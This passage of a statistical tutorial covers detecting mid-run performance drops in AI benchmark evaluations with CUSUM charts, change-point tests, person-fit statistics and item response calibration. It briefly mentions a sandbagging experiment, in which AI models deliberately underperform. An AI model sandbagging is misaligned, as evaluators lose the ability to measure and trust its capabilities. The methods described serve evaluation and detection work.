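From runs without any change, they found critical values of 8.1 to 8.8 at the 5% level, depending on the length of the test. They rounded these down to 8 for convenience and compared the results with Andrews's value of 8.85:

| Test length | Power (cut-off 8) | False alarms (cut-off 8) | False alarms (cut-off 8.85) | Average error in position |
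|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 items | 94–100% | 5.1–5.6% | 3.2–3.7% | 1.2–6.6 items |
| 60 items | 97–100% | 5.6–5.9% | 3.6–3.8% | 1.6–11.6 items |
| 80 items | 97–100% | 7.0–7.3% | 4.6–4.9% | 2.1–16.9 items |

The convenient cut-off produces too many false alarms on the longest test, while a cut-off of 8.85 keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% throughout with almost no loss of power. Errors in locating the change were largest when it could come anywhere, including very close to the end. Cheng and Shao conclude that detecting a change is much easier than locating it.

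Cheng and Shao simulated a gradual change, partly to make the task harder for a method designed for abrupt ones. But at the median setting of their model on a 40-item test, a typical response time falls from about 55 seconds to about 3 seconds on the first item after the change. Almost any method would detect a drop that large, so the near-perfect power gives little idea of how well the change-point test would detect a subtle change. The simulations do show that it tolerates a change that isn't perfectly abrupt.

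Results on a real exam were less clear. Cheng and Shao analysed five samples, totalling about 46,000 students, from a 30-item state mathematics test. At the 5% level, response times flagged 12.5% to 16% of the students, depending on the cut-off, while passes and fails flagged only about 3%. A method with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about 5% even if nobody changes, so the pass/fail results contain no sign that students ran short of time. Only 20% to 30% of the students flagged by their passes and fails were also flagged by their response times, not much more than would be expected by chance. Nobody knows which students were short of time, so we can't tell from this study which measure was right.

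For AI models, the closest equivalent of response time is probably the length of the response or of the reasoning before it, because latency also depends on how busy the servers are. A continuous measure like length can carry more information per item than a pass or fail. But a model that starts to write shorter answers has not necessarily become worse, just as a student who speeds up may still answer correctly.

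### Why repeated checks need a different standard

An evaluator who wants to stop a failing 400-item run early has to test the results as they come in, but repeating an ordinary significance test increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model normally passes 80% of items, and after every 40 items tests whether the pass rate so far is consistent with that figure. Ten tests at the 5% level give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a run with no change. Testing after every item raises this above 40%.

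A significance level describes a single decision on a fixed set of data, so it does not account for how long monitoring will continue. Any rule with the same small chance of a false alarm at each item will raise one if the run is long enough. Quality engineers therefore use the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before an alarm. The first section used its value when nothing has changed, which Wan and Keller (2023) call the in-control average run length in *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments*. This should be long, while the out-of-control average run length, its value when there is a problem, should be short.

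If the chance of a false alarm is the same at every item, the in-control average run length is 1 divided by that chance. Sinharay notes that, for 50 observations, the critical value falls from 3.16 to 2.354 when the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each new observation instead of the whole analysis. The lower value implies a false alarm every 20 observations on average, so a 400-item run would have about a one in a billion chance of finishing without one. Even with an average run length of 1,000 items, about a third of 400-item runs would produce a false alarm.

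### The CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. It scores each result by how much more probable it would be after the change than before, and keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of result t)

The total starts at 0, and the evaluator raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Suppose the pass rate is 80% before the change and 50% after it. Each pass adds ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.470 because passes are less probable after the change, and each fail adds ln(0.5/0.2) = +0.916 because fails are more probable. About two passes cancel out one fail.

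| Result | Added | S |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | −0.47 | 0 |
| Pass | −0.47 | 0 |
| Fail | +0.92 | 0.92 |
| Pass | −0.47 | 0.45 |
| Fail | +0.92 | 1.36 |
| Fail | +0.92 | 2.28 |
| Pass | −0.47 | 1.81 |
| Fail | +0.92 | 2.73 |

The reset to 0 is essential because it keeps a long good record from masking a recent decline. Without it, the total would fall by an average of 0.193 per item while the model was passing 80% of items, reaching about −48 after 250 items. After the drop, the total would then take more than 200 items just to return to 0.

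Because of the reset, the CUSUM also searches for the change-point as it runs. S_t is the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting positions for the change, or 0 if none of them favours a change. This is the same kind of search as for L_max, but it takes one addition per item because the pass rates before and after the change are fixed in advance. After an alarm, the last item at which the total was 0 gives an estimate of the change-point. In the table, the change would appear to start with the third result.

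A threshold of ln 1000 = 6.9 guarantees an in-control average run length of at least 1,000 items, for the following reasons:

- A pass multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.625 and a fail multiplies it by 2.5. When the model passes 80% of items, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.
- A ratio that starts at 1 and keeps an average of 1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. The same fact underlies e-processes, which a later section covers.
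- Each return of the total to 0 starts a new attempt to reach the threshold. Since at most 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 attempts on average, and every attempt uses at least one item.

The guarantee is conservative. In this example, an attempt lasts two items on average and about one in 4,700 succeeds, so the actual average run length is a little over 9,000 items. About 4% of 400-item runs with no change would produce a false alarm.

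After a drop to 50%, the total rises by 0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470 = 0.223 per item on average. It therefore takes about 6.9 / 0.223 = 31 items to reach the threshold, so in the running example the alarm would come at around item 281. The delay varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 17 items. The CUSUM is almost as fast as the looser block rule in the first section, which had a delay of 28 items and a false-alarm rate of 24%, and it has a sixth of that rule's false alarms. The stricter block rule had a delay of 38 items and a false-alarm rate of 2.4%.

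Raising the threshold to ln 10,000 = 9.2 makes false alarms about ten times rarer but adds only about 10 items to the delay. The CUSUM generally behaves this way because the average run length before a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, call the CUSUM optimal for detecting changes. It is optimal in the sense that it has the shortest worst-case delay among all rules with the same in-control average run length, if the observations are independent and the evaluator knows their distributions before and after the change.

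This CUSUM is much less effective if the drop is smaller than expected. The total tends to rise only when the pass rate is below 66%, the point at which passes and fails balance out. If the rate fell from 80% to 70%, the total would keep drifting back to 0, and an alarm would take roughly 300 items on average. A model that had passed 70% all along would set off the alarm just as often, so a baseline estimated too high would cause more false alarms. A fall to 20% would take about 11 items to detect. Evaluators who don't know what size of drop to expect can run several CUSUMs, each designed for a different drop, but they then need higher thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm rate down. Detecting rises requires a separate CUSUM.

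These methods can also track results other than passes and fails. Xie suggests monitoring calibration, refusals, users' corrections or the error rate for a particular group of users, and setting the alarm threshold from the system's behaviour in a reference period. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the system, send its outputs for human review or suspend a feature. In an evaluation, the equivalent would be to pause the run and inspect the log before using more computing time.

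### CUSUMs for items of different difficulty

On most benchmarks, a fixed score for each fail would cause false alarms whenever the model reached a hard section. Item response theory (IRT) solves this by giving each item its own pass probability. *Detecting cheating in UIT using CUSUMs* (Tendeiro, 2011) presents a CUSUM by Armstrong and Shi, which scores each result by comparing the item's normal pass probability with its pass probability under the suspected behaviour.

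Take a fall in ability of 1.39, as in the running example, on items with a discrimination of 1. It divides the odds of passing each item by four:

| Chance of a pass before | Chance of a pass after | Added by a pass | Added by a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | −0.14 | +1.25 |
| 80% | 50% | −0.47 | +0.92 |
| 30% | 10% | −1.13 | +0.25 |

A fail on the easiest item counts about five times as much as a fail on the hardest. Passing the hardest item is strong evidence that the model's performance has not dropped. If the pass probabilities are correct, the likelihood ratio still averages 1 on every item when nothing has changed, so the threshold of ln 1000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 items for any mix of difficulties.

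The suspected behaviour also needs a statistical model, and it may not be a fall in ability. An AI model that gave up and guessed at random on four-option questions would pass 25% of them regardless of difficulty. Tendeiro and Meijer (2012), in *A CUSUM to detect person misfit*, point out that the optimality of likelihood-ratio CUSUMs depends on how accurately both normal and abnormal behaviour are modelled. In their simulations, CUSUMs based on new models of cheating and random guessing outperformed some of the more common statistics, especially for cheating.

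An evaluator with no particular behaviour in mind can add up residuals instead. A residual is the difference between the result, 1 or 0, and the item's pass probability. van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000), in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, describe a pair of sums for a test of N items:

C⁺_k = max(0, C⁺_(k−1) + (X_k − P_k)/N)

C⁻_k = min(0, C⁻_(k−1) + (X_k − P_k)/N)

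A series of unexpected passes pushes C⁺ up, and a series of unexpected failures pushes C⁻ down. The method also works for tasks with partial credit, where the expected score replaces P.

Standard control charts for normally distributed measurements subtract half the shift the engineer wants to detect from each observation, and use a threshold of 4 or 5 standard deviations. According to van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, these settings correspond to a two-sided significance level of about 0.0027. If that is the chance of a false alarm at each observation, the average run length before a false alarm is about 370 items, and most 400-item runs would raise one. The settings are also unsuitable for single pass/fail results, whose residuals can take only two values and are far from normally distributed. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer therefore simulated response patterns without misfit and chose bounds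 that the sums crossed in only 5% of tests. Unlike an average run length, these bounds control the chance of a false alarm over the whole test, which suits a benchmark of fixed length.

Another option is to add up results in batches. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer found that residuals from sets of ten or more items are close enough to normal for theoretical thresholds to work. *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2001) confirms that false-alarm rates matched their intended levels when the batches were not too small and there were enough of them, and reports that the CUSUMs detected more misfitting patterns than other person-fit statistics. Batches of ten would leave a 400-item run with 40 points to plot, but an alarm could come only at the end of a batch.

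Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer list two advantages of the CUSUM over l_z. It works while the test is in progress, and a plot of the sums shows roughly where the unusual answers began. However, the plot can mislead when the analyst calculates the pass probabilities from the final ability estimate. Two simulated examinees in Wan and Keller illustrate the problem. Both took a 40-item test, with CUSUM bounds of ±0.114.

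One examinee answered normally up to item 30 and then guessed, with a 20% chance of passing each of the last ten items. The guessing lowered the estimated ability from 0.54 to 0.04, which made the earlier, normal answers look too good. C⁺ crossed the upper bound at items 24 and 29, before the guessing began, while C⁻ crossed the lower bound only at item 40. The other examinee failed the first nine items and then recovered. C⁻ fell to −0.105 at item 9 but never reached the lower bound. The only alarms came at items 37 and 39, where C⁺ was above the upper bound because the examinee was doing better than the reduced ability estimate predicted.

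The running example would behave similarly. On the first 250 items, the model does better than its overall pass rate of 68.75%. If the bounds of Wan and Keller are scaled up to 400 items, C⁺ would cross the upper bound at around item 140, more than 100 items before the change. An analyst who assumed that the change happened at the alarm would look in the wrong part of the log. The turning point in the plot, where C⁺ stops rising and C⁻ starts falling, is a better guide to the change's location.

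L_max avoids this problem because it estimates a separate ability for each part of the run. Sinharay reports that L_max had more power than several CUSUM-based person-fit statistics in a simulation of abrupt changes. The CUSUM's optimality assumes that the evaluator knows the pass rates before and after the change, so this result doesn't contradict it. An evaluator with reliable results from earlier runs can use a likelihood-ratio CUSUM during the run. One who has only the finished log is better off with L_max, though it still treats every item's difficulty as known.

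## When ability and item difficulty are only estimated

The CUSUM in the previous section is set to detect a drop from 80% to 50%. If an evaluator uses it on a model that passes 60% of items throughout the run, it will give an early false alarm. Each pass subtracts 0.470 from the total and each fail adds 0.916, so the total rises by 0.4 × 0.916 − 0.6 × 0.470 = 0.085 per item on average. At that rate, it would reach the threshold of 6.9 after about 82 items. The true average is closer to 60 items because the total can't fall below 0, so a lucky series of passes at the start doesn't delay the alarm.

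The table shows what the same CUSUM does with other constant pass rates.

| True pass rate, constant | Average number of items before a false alarm | 400-item runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 9,000 | about 4% |
| 75% | about 1,200 | about a quarter |
| 70% | about 280 | about three-quarters |
| 60% | about 60 | nearly all |

If the true pass rate is below the balance point of about 66%, the total climbs steadily and eventually triggers an alarm. Above that point, an alarm requires an unlucky excess of failures, but the excess needed shrinks quickly as the baseline error grows. Overestimating the pass rate by five percentage points raises the false-alarm rate from 4% to about 25%.

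An evaluator can sometimes recognise a wrong baseline by restarting the CUSUM after each alarm. A model with a constant pass rate of 60% would trigger an alarm about every 60 items from the start of the run. In the running example, the CUSUM would usually raise no alarm for the first 250 items and then one about every 30. This check needs a long stretch of normal behaviour before the change, so it helps little when the change comes early.

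### Estimating the baseline from the first items

If the model has no earlier results, the evaluator can estimate the baseline from the start of the run. For a true pass rate of 80%, the standard error of the estimate is 5.7 percentage points after 50 items and 4 points after 100. The 95% margins are about 11 and 8 points, and an error of 5 points already causes serious problems. A model with a true rate of 75% will pass at least 80% of its first 50 items about a quarter of the time, and at least 80% of its first 100 about 15% of the time. In those cases the evaluator sets the baseline at least 5 points too high, which corresponds to the second row of the table or worse. A baseline that is too low delays the alarm after a real drop.

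A longer baseline is more likely to include the change itself. Suppose the drop from 80% to 50% comes after item 25 instead of item 250. The first 50 items then have an average pass rate of 65%. If the evaluator treats this rate as normal and sets the CUSUM to detect the usual fall in ability of 1.39, the CUSUM is tuned to a drop from 65% to 32%. The model's actual rate of 50% is almost exactly at the balance point between those rates, so an alarm takes about 150 items on average instead of about 30.

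With a 100-item baseline, the estimate is 57.5% and the CUSUM is set to detect a drop to 25%. The average wait rises to roughly 900 items, but only 300 remain in the run. Doubling the baseline period made the estimate more precise but moved it closer to the behaviour after the change, which is how an early shift can go undetected.

An analyst can also do without a baseline period and recompute L_max after every item, with a threshold high enough for repeated testing, so that no stretch of the run has to be declared normal in advance. But with only 25 items before the change, the standard error of the gap between the two rates can't be much below 8 percentage points, however long the run continues. Even after all 400 items, the statistic at the true split would average only about 10, barely above the 5% critical value of 8.85 for a single test at the end. An analyst who followed the usual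 advice to skip the first 60 items would not test that split.

Change-detection methods usually fix the false-alarm rate for a known baseline. In 2006, the statistician Yajun Mei instead fixed how quickly the detector must catch a given level of behaviour after the change, then looked for the procedure with the least frequent false alarms across all possible baselines. This suits an evaluator who doesn't know whether a model normally passes 75% or 90% of items but is certain that 50% would be unacceptable. The false-alarm rate still depends on the unknown baseline, so the evaluator can't state a single figure for it.

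### What a normal l_z looks like when ability is estimated

The usual cut-offs for the person-fit statistic l_z are also too cautious when ability is estimated, because the analyst picks the ability that best fits the answers, which removes some of the variation l_z is meant to measure.

In the two-parameter model, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which the weighted residuals cancel out:

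Σ a(X − P) = 0

Let I be the Fisher information, Σ a²P(1 − P), and let b̄ be the average difficulty of the items, with each item weighted by its share of I. The variance V in the formula for l_z then splits into two parts:

V = Σ a²P(1 − P)(b − b̄)² + I(ability − b̄)²

The first part depends on the spread of the items' difficulties. The second depends on how far the model's ability is from the average difficulty, and it disappears once the analyst estimates ability from the same answers. An analyst who still divides by √V gets a statistic that varies too little.

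Tom Snijders published a general correction in 2001. For maximum-likelihood estimates in the two-parameter model, it amounts to dividing by the square root of the first part alone. If all items have the same difficulty, the first part is also 0 and there is nothing left to test, which is why l_z was 0 in the earlier example with 400 identical items.

The size of the correction depends on the benchmark. In the earlier example, a model with constant ability passes 82.5% of 200 easier items and 55% of 200 harder ones. The correction reduces V from 71.4 to 33.2, so l_z has a standard deviation of about 0.68. A cut-off of −1.28, meant to flag 10% of normal runs, would flag only about 3%. On the benchmark with more extreme items, a model with the same score passes about 98% of the easier items and 40% of the harder ones. Its ability is very close to b̄, so the standard deviation stays at almost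 exactly 1.

The correction restores the intended false-alarm rate, but it can't recover much evidence of a shift. On the first of these benchmarks, the drop from 80% to 50% gave an average l_z of −0.45. Correcting the denominator changes this to about −0.66. With a cut-off of −1.28, that raises the chance of detection from roughly 11% to 27%, which is still poor for such a large drop.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took their 10% cut-off of −0.87 from the results of real language models. The 10% cut-off in the example above also happens to be −0.87, so estimating ability could alone explain why theirs was closer to 0 than the theoretical −1.28. But other factors probably contributed. They estimated abilities with a prior, which pulls the estimates towards the average and shifts l_z further, and real peculiarities of the models would widen the distribution.

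The researchers also fitted the item parameters to these same models' answers. Parameters fitted to a set of answers tend to make those answers look more regular than they are, so a new model may have a somewhat lower l_z even if it behaves normally. An auditor could check for this by leaving each model out of the calibration before calculating its l_z. The cut-off is also imprecise, because only 17 of the 171 models lie below it. Its actual false-positive rate could easily be between about 6% and 15%.

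### Weak models have stranger answer patterns

A single cut-off may also treat strong and weak models differently. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 71 language models on 100 multiple-choice medical questions in each of 11 topics. After dropping questions that measured something different from the rest of their topic, they fitted a two-parameter model to each topic and calculated a person-fit statistic closely related to l_z. For models with an ability below −1 on a topic, the statistic's distribution was wider and had a longer tail of improbable answer patterns. But improbable patterns also appeared among average and strong models, so the statistic was not just another measure of ability.

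Among the weak models, the improbable patterns mostly came from correct answers to very hard questions, those that fewer than 20% of models got right. Luo and colleagues attribute these to models responding to the format of a question instead of its content. Guessing would have a similar effect. The two-parameter model has no minimum pass rate, so it might give a weak model a 3% chance on a hard question even though a random guess among four options would succeed 25% of the time. Each lucky guess would then subtract about 3.4 from the numerator of l_z.

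A scoring system can create the same kind of floor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a minimum pass rate to their item response models improved the fit on only one of eight benchmarks, as measured by AIC, which penalises extra parameters. That benchmark was HarmBench, which they used for the sandbagging experiment. They suggest that a lenient judge may have passed some answers regardless of the model's ability.

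This matters for abrupt shifts because a strong model that deteriorates partway through a run answers like a weak one from then on. Some of the misfit in its later answers may come from guessing or lenient scoring. That could make the shift easier to notice, but an ordinary weak model can produce the same signal. Separate cut-offs for different levels of ability would be fairer, but splitting 171 models into ten groups would leave only about 17 in each, far too few to estimate a 10th percentile.

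The items can also be at fault. Codex Mini, an OpenAI model that ranked third overall, answered 88.5% of the easiest questions correctly but 98.1% of those in the next tier. More than a dozen other models in the upper half of the ranking showed the same reversal, though it was usually smaller. Faulty answer keys or badly estimated difficulties are a more plausible explanation for such a widely shared pattern than a separate problem in each model.

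### Item parameters borrowed from other models

Difficulty and discrimination are estimates as well. Even if an analyst knew an item's discrimination and the ability of every model in the calibration, an estimate of the item's difficulty from 170 models' answers would have a standard error of about 0.17. With 1,000 respondents, it would be about 0.07.

Errors of this size do little harm if they are independent from item to item. Averaged over 250 items before a split and 150 after it, they would shift the estimated difference in ability by only about 0.02. An error shared by a whole block of items does far more harm because it does not average out. Suppose items 251 to 400 are on average 0.65 harder for this model than the calibration indicates. A model with constant ability would then pass 80% of the first 250 items and about 68% of the rest. The one-sided statistic W at item 250 would average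 2.7, which is also its 5% critical value, so the test would raise a false alarm in at least about half of such runs.

Longer runs make this worse because random variation shrinks with more items but calibration error does not. With ten times as many items, an error of only about 0.2 between the two parts would have the same effect. A very long evaluation can therefore produce overwhelming statistical evidence of a shift that comes only from errors in the item parameters.

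Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. If an item happens to divide the calibration models perfectly, with every stronger model passing and every weaker one failing, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. This is more likely to happen by chance when there are few models, so an analyst who selects the items with the highest estimated discrimination will select many whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

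Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by randomly splitting their models into two halves of fewer than 100 each. They fitted the item response model to each half, selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half, and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Averaged over ten random splits, the selected items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

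Overestimating item discrimination can make a person-fit test flag a normal model. Suppose a test has 25 items, each with an estimated discrimination of 4 and a difficulty 0.8 below the model's ability, which the auditor knows from earlier runs. The predicted pass rate is 96%. If the true discrimination is only 28% of the estimate, the model will pass 71% of the items and its l_z will average about −6.5, even though its behaviour is normal. If the true discrimination is 76% of the estimate, the pass rate is 92% and l_z averages about −1.1. Priors greatly reduce the problem in this example, but the remaining bias would still push many normal models below a cut-off of −0.87.

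More elaborate models of the items need even more data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried a model with four parameters per item, which had about 5,000 parameters for about 170 AI models on the larger benchmarks. On several benchmarks it fitted worse than the three-parameter model, which it contains as a special case. This is impossible at the true optimum, so the fitting procedure had failed to find it.

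Collecting more answers from the same models doesn't solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries to one model can reduce the noise in its responses but don't add independent respondents. Similarly, if models from one developer tend to fail the same questions, they provide less information about difficulty than the same number of unrelated models. The 192 models in the safety study include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 from Mistral.

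Takayama and Shimizu propose a method for getting more information from each model. On multiple-choice questions, some models output the probability they assign to the correct option, which is more informative than whether they chose it. The method puts these probabilities and ordinary passes and fails on one scale. In their simulations, adding models that output probabilities improved the item parameter estimates more efficiently than adding models with only passes and fails. When every observation had equal weight, adding the noisier pass/fail results to an already precise sample could even increase the error.

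The method assumes that both types of response measure the same tendency, which may not hold across setups. Takayama and Shimizu applied it to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, using results from two public leaderboards, and found that estimated ability shifted systematically between the two evaluation protocols. Item parameters from one protocol may therefore be wrong for another. Models that reason before answering usually can't provide such a probability directly, because the answer depends on the reasoning they write first.

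### Item parameters borrowed from people

Calibrating item difficulty on people could solve the shortage of respondents, since a popular human test may have thousands. But an item that is hard for people may not be equally hard for a language model, and the model's answers may vary around the prediction more or less than people's do.

Psychometricians check the second point with infit, which compares the actual variation in the answers to an item with the variation that the fitted model predicts:

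infit = Σ (X − E)² / Σ Var(X)

Here E is the expected answer, Var(X) is the predicted variance of the answer, and the sums run over all respondents. Infit has an expected value of about 1. A higher value means the answers are more erratic than predicted, and a lower value means they are more predictable.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, calibrated 14 questions about digital skills on 6,245 Korean adults, who rated on a four-point scale whether they could do tasks such as sending a file. Song and Hong then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, answer as 1,300 invented people with a matching mix of ages, education levels, regions and sexes. Using the parameters from the human calibration, the model's answers had an infit of 0.45 to 0.68 on 12 of the 14 questions, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 for people.

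The other two questions had infits of 1.46 and 1.78. Both asked about scanning for malware, which the model treated as much harder, relative to the other tasks, than people did, by about 1.8 units on the ability scale. When Song and Hong re-estimated the difficulties from the model's answers while keeping the human rating thresholds, the infits of these two questions fell to 0.73 and 1.08.

This was a single model playing survey respondents, and the questions had no right answers. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how models behave on benchmarks, but they illustrate two ways that human parameters can cause a detector to make errors.

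First, unusually regular answers can hide a shift. Suppose human parameters predict that a model will pass 80% of the easier items and 20% of the harder ones, but it actually passes 90% and 10%. The infit would be about 0.63, within the range that Song and Hong observed. If a 400-item run has equal numbers of both kinds, l_z will average about +5. A shift that lowered it by 3 would leave it at +2, and the analyst would conclude that the pattern fits unusually well. Testing for a fall from the model's own normal value would expose the shift, but the analyst would need earlier runs to establish that value.

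The second is through wrong difficulties. If an item has a discrimination of 1 and human data predict a pass rate of 80%, but the item is 1.8 units harder than estimated, the true pass rate is about 40%. A block of such items would look like a bigger drop than the one in the running example. They would have little effect on a change-point test if they were scattered among hundreds of ordinary items, though each would still add to the misfit that l_z measures.

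Song and Hong also calibrated the questions using only the language model's answers. Both sets of answers then led to similar judgments about which questions fitted badly, because the model's regularity widened the spread of estimated difficulties instead of lowering infit. Calibrating on AI models is therefore better for AI evaluations, but it brings back the shortage of respondents.

### Estimating the change-points and the item parameters together

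Ordinary calibration assumes that every respondent behaves the same way throughout. If many respondents get worse towards the end, the late items will appear harder than they are. *A Latent Variable Model with Change-Points* deals with this by estimating the item parameters, the abilities and each respondent's change-point together. It gives the log odds of a pass on each item as:

log odds = d + a × ability, up to the respondent's change-point

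log odds = d + a × ability + γ, after it

The parameter d measures how easy the item is, and γ is a negative number that sets how much harder the item becomes after the change. Because the analyst doesn't know any respondent's ability or change-point, the method averages over all possible values of both, weighted by their probability. It then finds the item parameters that make the full set of answers most probable. The analyst can use these parameters to calculate the probability that a particular respondent changed after item 20, after item 21 and so on, or never.

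In the simulations with all parameters unknown, 1,000 respondents answered 30 items and about half of them changed. The method recovered the item parameters well, usually with an average error below 0.1. Its success in locating the changes is harder to judge:

| Where changes could occur | Average error in position | Average error if the analyst declared that nobody changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15 items | 2.1 items | about 2.4 items |
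| Last 10 items | 1.7 items | about 2.0 items |
| Last 5 items | 1.1 items | about 1.3 items |

The right-hand column is calculated from the distribution of change-points used in the simulations. By this measure, the method, with an error of one or two items, does only slightly better than ignoring the changes. This is probably because the tests are short, with at most 15 answers after a respondent changes. Here the joint model is more useful for protecting the item parameters from the changes than for finding the respondents who changed.

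It also found plausible changes in real data. On a high-stakes test with 2,568 respondents and 28 items, a model with changes from item 20 onwards fitted better than one without any, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The method used only answers, yet the respondents it identified as changing typically had less time left.

*A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (Wallin and Bhaktha, 2026) applies the same idea to response times. It adds a shift after each respondent's change-point to a response-time model much like the one Cheng and Shao used. In simulations with 256 respondents and 20 items, the average error in the change-point's position ranged from 0.13 to 0.76 items. When 40% of respondents changed, the errors were between 0.2 and 0.8 items, compared with about 0.9 to 1.8 if nobody had been declared to change. Response times located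 the changes much better than passes and fails did in the earlier study, though the simulations differ too much for a direct comparison.

Adding respondents helped less than lengthening the test. With 20 items, increasing the number of respondents from 200 to 1,800 reduced the average error only from 0.28 to 0.24 items. With 40 items and 600 respondents, the average error was 0.18 items. Wallin and Bhaktha explain that once there are enough respondents to estimate the shared parameters, the amount of information each changing respondent provides limits accuracy. This is encouraging for AI evaluations, which often have few models but many items.

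However, the model requires an opening stretch in which nobody changes, and the simulations treat its length as known. The effects of a change are also hard to estimate for items just after this stretch, since few respondents have changed by then. When changes could start early in the test, the average bias on the first such item was between −0.13 and −0.29, for true effects between 0.3 and 0.8.

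### Removing suspect answers before calibrating

In a simpler approach, the analyst fits an ordinary item response model, looks for respondents who seem to have changed, removes their answers after the estimated change-points, and refits the item parameters. The new parameters may reveal other changes, so the analyst repeats these steps until the results settle.

The first round is the weak point because its parameters are estimated from data that already contain the shifts it is meant to detect. Suppose 80% of models would normally pass a late item, but only 50% of models that have changed by then pass it. If half of the calibration models have changed, the overall pass rate is 65% and the item looks about 0.77 units harder than it is. A new model that falls from 80% to 50% then appears to be only 15 percentage points below expectation, which is half of the true drop.

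If every calibration model gets worse at the same point, the item parameters absorb the whole drop. This could easily happen with AI models if evaluators give them all the same items in the same order in one growing context, and performance declines once the context reaches a certain length. The late items will then look harder, and repeating the cleaning steps won't help because no model stands out. The evaluators would need to run the calibration in fresh contexts or vary the item order.

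Cleaning also removes good data. A test with a 10% false-positive rate would flag about 17 of 171 normal models. If weak models produce more improbable patterns, as in the medical study, the analyst will remove them disproportionately. The calibration then loses precision at low ability levels, where a model ends up after a sharp drop.

*A Latent Variable Model with Change-Points* reports how removing the answers after each estimated change-point affects ability estimates when the item parameters are already known. In one condition with changes in the last 10 of 30 items, this reduced the average bias for affected respondents from 0.26 to 0.02. Their root mean square error stayed about the same, going from 0.425 to 0.432, because the shorter records made the estimates noisier. The study reports that ignoring the changes made abilities look too high, which is puzzling because extra failures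 at the end of a test should make them look too low.

### What a single new model lacks

All of these methods estimate item properties and typical changes from a population, so they need many respondents who answer the same items, and enough of those respondents must change. An evaluator with one new model has only one record, and can't tell from it whether item 300 is hard for all respondents or only for this model after a shift.

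The evaluator can still borrow item parameters from other models and calculate the probability of each change-point in the new run, but the result also depends on how common the evaluator assumes changes are. Ten items at a pass rate of 50% instead of 80% typically favour a change by about 9 to 1. The probability of a change is then about 90% if half of all runs contain a change at that point, but below 10% if only 1% do. In the running example, the 150 items after the change would outweigh almost any starting assumption, so the assumption matters mainly for changes close to the end of a run.

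Even with 150 items, errors in the item parameters don't average out if a whole block shares them. One safeguard is to require a shift larger than calibration error could plausibly produce. The evaluator can estimate that margin by leaving each model out of the calibration in turn and measuring how much its estimated ability differs between the same two blocks of items. If differences of up to 0.65 are common among models with no known change, the evaluator can subtract 0.65 from the observed fall before dividing by its standard error. In the running example, this reduces W at item 250 from 6.2 to 3.3, which is still above the critical value of 2.70. However, a drop from 80% to 70%, a fall of 0.54 in ability, would be smaller than the margin and would no longer count as evidence of a change, however long the run.

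## When a model's strengths differ from subject to subject

Calibration on other AI models shows how hard the items are for those models. Some items may be much easier or harder for a new model, for example because its developers used different training data. If its weak subjects come late in the run, its pass rate will drop when it reaches them, even if its behaviour never changes.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

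Suppose each item appears once, in a fixed order, and nobody knows how difficult it is for this particular model. The pass rate falls after item 250. Either the model's ability fell by some amount δ at that point, or its ability stayed the same and items 251 to 400 are harder for it by δ than the analyst assumed. In the two-parameter model, the log odds of passing any of those items are:

If the model changed: a × [(ability − δ) − b] = a × (ability − b − δ)

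If the items are harder: a × [ability − (b + δ)] = a × (ability − b − δ)

For each item, the two explanations imply the same chance of a pass, so they also give any sequence of 400 results the same probability. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, however long the run continues. An analyst who considered the explanations equally likely before the run should still do so afterwards. Any test that detects the change 90% of the time will also raise a false alarm 90% of the time when the items are harder by the same amount.

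If each item can have its own pass probability for this model, and the model attempts each item only once, differences between the items can explain any pattern of results, with or without the IRT formula.

*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) proves a similar result about the wording of questions. It treats a model's result on a question as the sum of the model's true accuracy, an effect of the wording, and noise. When a benchmark's wordings are not independent samples of the ways to ask each question, an analyst can add a constant to the accuracy and subtract it from the wording effect without changing the distribution of the results. The proof doesn't concern order or time, but the algebra is the same.

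The responses alone therefore can't decide between a changed model and harder items. The missing information has to come from somewhere else:

- Calibration shows whether other models also do worse on items 251 to 400. It can reveal items that are hard for everyone, but not items that are hard only for this model.
- Random order makes it unlikely that the harder items all come after the same point.
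- Repetition compares the model with itself on the same item, so the item's difficulty cancels out.
- A second signal, such as a server log that records a change of model version at item 251, can support one explanation independently of the scores.

### A false change-point and a hidden one

Suppose a benchmark has 200 chemistry questions followed by 200 law questions. Other models do equally well on the two subjects, so calibration gives every item the same difficulty and discrimination. A new model answers 85% of the chemistry questions and 55% of the law questions correctly, and would do so whatever order the questions came in.

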